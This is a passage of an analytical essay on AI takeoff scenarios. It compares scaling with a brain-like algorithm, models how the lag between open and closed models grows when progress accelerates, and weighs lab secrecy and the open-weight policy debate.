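Another objection is that evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm might contain, say, 20 separate innovations. Developers could find a few of them, build a general AI that was mediocre or very expensive, and spend years looking for the rest. But copying can be more abrupt than inventing. Engineers developed the steam engine gradually, yet someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

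Other commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* discuss why several newer network designs match the transformer without clearly beating it. One takes this as a sign that most gains come from scale. Another replies that the designs may share a limitation that a different approach would avoid.

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that there is little room for recursive self-improvement if the brain is already close to the limits of efficiency. This weakens the overhang argument less, because an AI that merely matched the brain could still run in millions of copies. A comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* takes a middle position, estimating that better software could bring roughly a 100-fold improvement, give or take a factor of ten, over 6 to 12 months before progress had to wait for new hardware.

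The brain is good evidence that an efficient general learner is possible. It is much weaker evidence that developers would turn the first impressive version into superintelligence in 30 person-years, a number Byrnes presents as a guess. His expectation that language models will remain ordinary research tools, like search engines, also looks weaker now that METR has estimated that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If language models help to find the new algorithm, the discovery is more likely to come from a company that already owns many chips instead of an unknown group in a basement.

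### What a four-month lag means when the leader speeds up

Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026. If the best closed models start to improve twice as fast, the same four-month lag will mean twice the difference in ability.

Whether the lag stays at four months depends on whether open developers speed up too. In the table, the gap in ability is the number of months of progress at the old pace:

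| Months since the leader doubled its pace | Gap if open developers double theirs four months later | Gap if they keep the old pace | Lag in calendar months if they keep the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 24 | 8 | 28 | 14 |

For the first four months, the measured lag is the same in both cases, because the open models are still catching up with what the leader did before it sped up. The lag stays at four months while the gap in ability doubles, so a government that watched only the lag would notice the change late.

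Unreleased models widen the gap further. One of the unreleased Anthropic models in METR's assessment finished training in July 2026, according to The Indian Express, and was still unreleased in early November. If it were released then and an open model matched it four months later, the open model would arrive at least seven months after the Anthropic model finished training. If progress were twice as fast as before, that delay would equal 14 months of progress at the old pace.

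Distillation can't close this part of the gap, because outsiders can't query a model that a laboratory uses only internally. Followers can still close it by using published methods and hiring staff from other laboratories, though they also need enough chips to use what they learn. Open developers can also speed up their own research with AI, including closed models that anyone can pay to use.

### Secrecy as research speeds up

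Anthropic's redactions are an example of how a leader can slow the spread of methods. According to METR, Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently thinks that knowledge, and not just chips, would help its rivals go faster. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks. A rival could use that analysis to decide where to spend its money, but outsiders need it to judge whether the acceleration will last.

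Anthropic had kept an advance to itself before. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, the company credited the gains it could identify to human research and withheld the details as "research-sensitive". If the advance was worth eight months of ordinary progress and took two, it put Anthropic about six months further ahead until others found something similar. Rivals copied OpenAI's reasoning models within months, so such secrecy probably doesn't last for years, but each month of it is worth more when the leader is moving faster.

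A thief could erase the lag by copying the weights. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to take serious steps to make its AI harder to steal by the time AI doubles the company's rate of progress. METR's central estimate is that the company is already at or near that point.

Secrecy would matter even more on Byrnes's route. He thinks people could slow such a takeoff only if one group were far ahead, kept its algorithm secret and spent its lead on testing. He expects this to gain months at best. He also says the researchers most likely to find the algorithm are working with small models and publishing what they learn.

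### Who could run the loop

The large laboratories are the obvious candidates to build a self-improvement loop, though they differ in how openly they want one. OpenAI is working towards an automated researcher but has said rapid self-improvement isn't necessarily something to pursue, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Elon Musk seems keener, and said in March 2026 that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as xAI improved its Grok models.

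New companies have far less computing power than established ones. Ineffable Intelligence, which may try to automate some of its own research, raised $1.1 billion. OpenAI has budgeted $50 billion for computing in 2026, and at that rate it would spend $1.1 billion in about eight days. Companies like Ineffable therefore need either a partner with chips or a method that needs fewer of them.

States have more options. A rich state could build its own data centres, and a state with a leading laboratory on its territory could take control of the laboratory. Others could try to steal a model's weights, but they would still need chips to run and improve the model.

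Open communities are at the greatest disadvantage if scaling leads to AGI. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that current open models are not capable enough to start improving themselves, and that laboratories behind the frontier lack the computing power to use them for self-improvement. The writer works for a company that serves open models and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the low computing power of training runs conducted over the internet supports it. People with an open model can still improve scaffolds and run small experiments.

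The order could change if AGI needs only a small, efficient algorithm:

| Who | If AGI comes from scaling | If it comes from a small algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Large laboratories | Best placed, with the most chips and the best unreleased models | Can run the most copies, but may not be first |
| New companies | Need a partner with chips | Could be first |
| States | Need data centres and a leading model | Could use a published algorithm at once if they have chips |
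| Open communities | Limited to scaffolds and small experiments | Could train the system themselves |

Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train superintelligence once the method is known, but the number of copies each could run would depend on its chips. If each copy ran on one chip, a company with a million chips could run a million copies, while a group with ten chips could run only ten. Publishing the algorithm would let small groups take part, but it would also give the biggest owners of chips an enormous research workforce.

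### Restrict release or keep models open?

Two open letters published within four days of each other in July 2026 called for different policies. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations called for wider use of open-weight models, and that more than 270 had signed by 3 August. In the other letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which drew more than 1,300 signatures, employees of leading AI companies warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to slow frontier development.

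The two demands are compatible in principle, since a government could slow the most advanced work and still allow the release of weaker models. danielms wants something close to this, a halt to frontier development without a ban on open weights. The conflict becomes sharper once a model can do AI research well, because publishing its weights would let anyone with enough chips run a team of automated researchers. An agreement to slow down would then have to cover everyone with that many chips.

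People who favour openness worry more about one group getting far ahead of the others. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam calls concentrated power the greatest risk. He thinks competition between several closed companies already reduces it, and that open models reduce it further. He would reconsider if he believed a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction. Byrnes thinks the first superintelligence probably could pose such a risk, and that banning closed AI wouldn't help. He argues that a small group could ignore the ban, and that sharing the method would make the takeoff even faster.

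Openness can also speed up a takeoff on the scaling route. With the earlier numbers for Burtsev's model, two laboratories sustain acceleration only because each also gains from the other's progress. If secrecy cut that gain from 0.3 units to 0.1 for every unit the other made, each laboratory's total would fall from 1.1 to 0.9 and the acceleration would die out. Sharing methods can therefore keep the leader's advantage small while speeding up the whole industry.

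If scaling leads to AGI, withholding the weights of a model that can do research would keep them from rivals who have chips but no comparable model. If a small algorithm is enough, the idea matters more than any particular set of weights, and ideas are hard to control. Byrnes points out that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway, and the restrictions were struck down as unconstitutional.

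National rivalry complicates any restriction, because most of the capable open models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open models a national priority so that it doesn't leave the field to China. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* opposes restrictions mainly because they could harm innovation and liberty. Neither argument resolves the problem that a model that is safe when released may later help somebody automate research.

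Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that the government give laboratories legal protection to cooperate on security, which competition law can discourage. In return, the laboratories would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the risks. The tests would need to cover how much a model speeds up AI research, as well as whether it helps with hacking or weapons. If laboratories released models a year after finishing them and the pace of progress doubled, the public would go from 12 to 24 months of progress behind, measured at the old pace. Shortening the delay to six months would keep the gap at 12 months, but would halve the time available to find out whether a model was safe to release.
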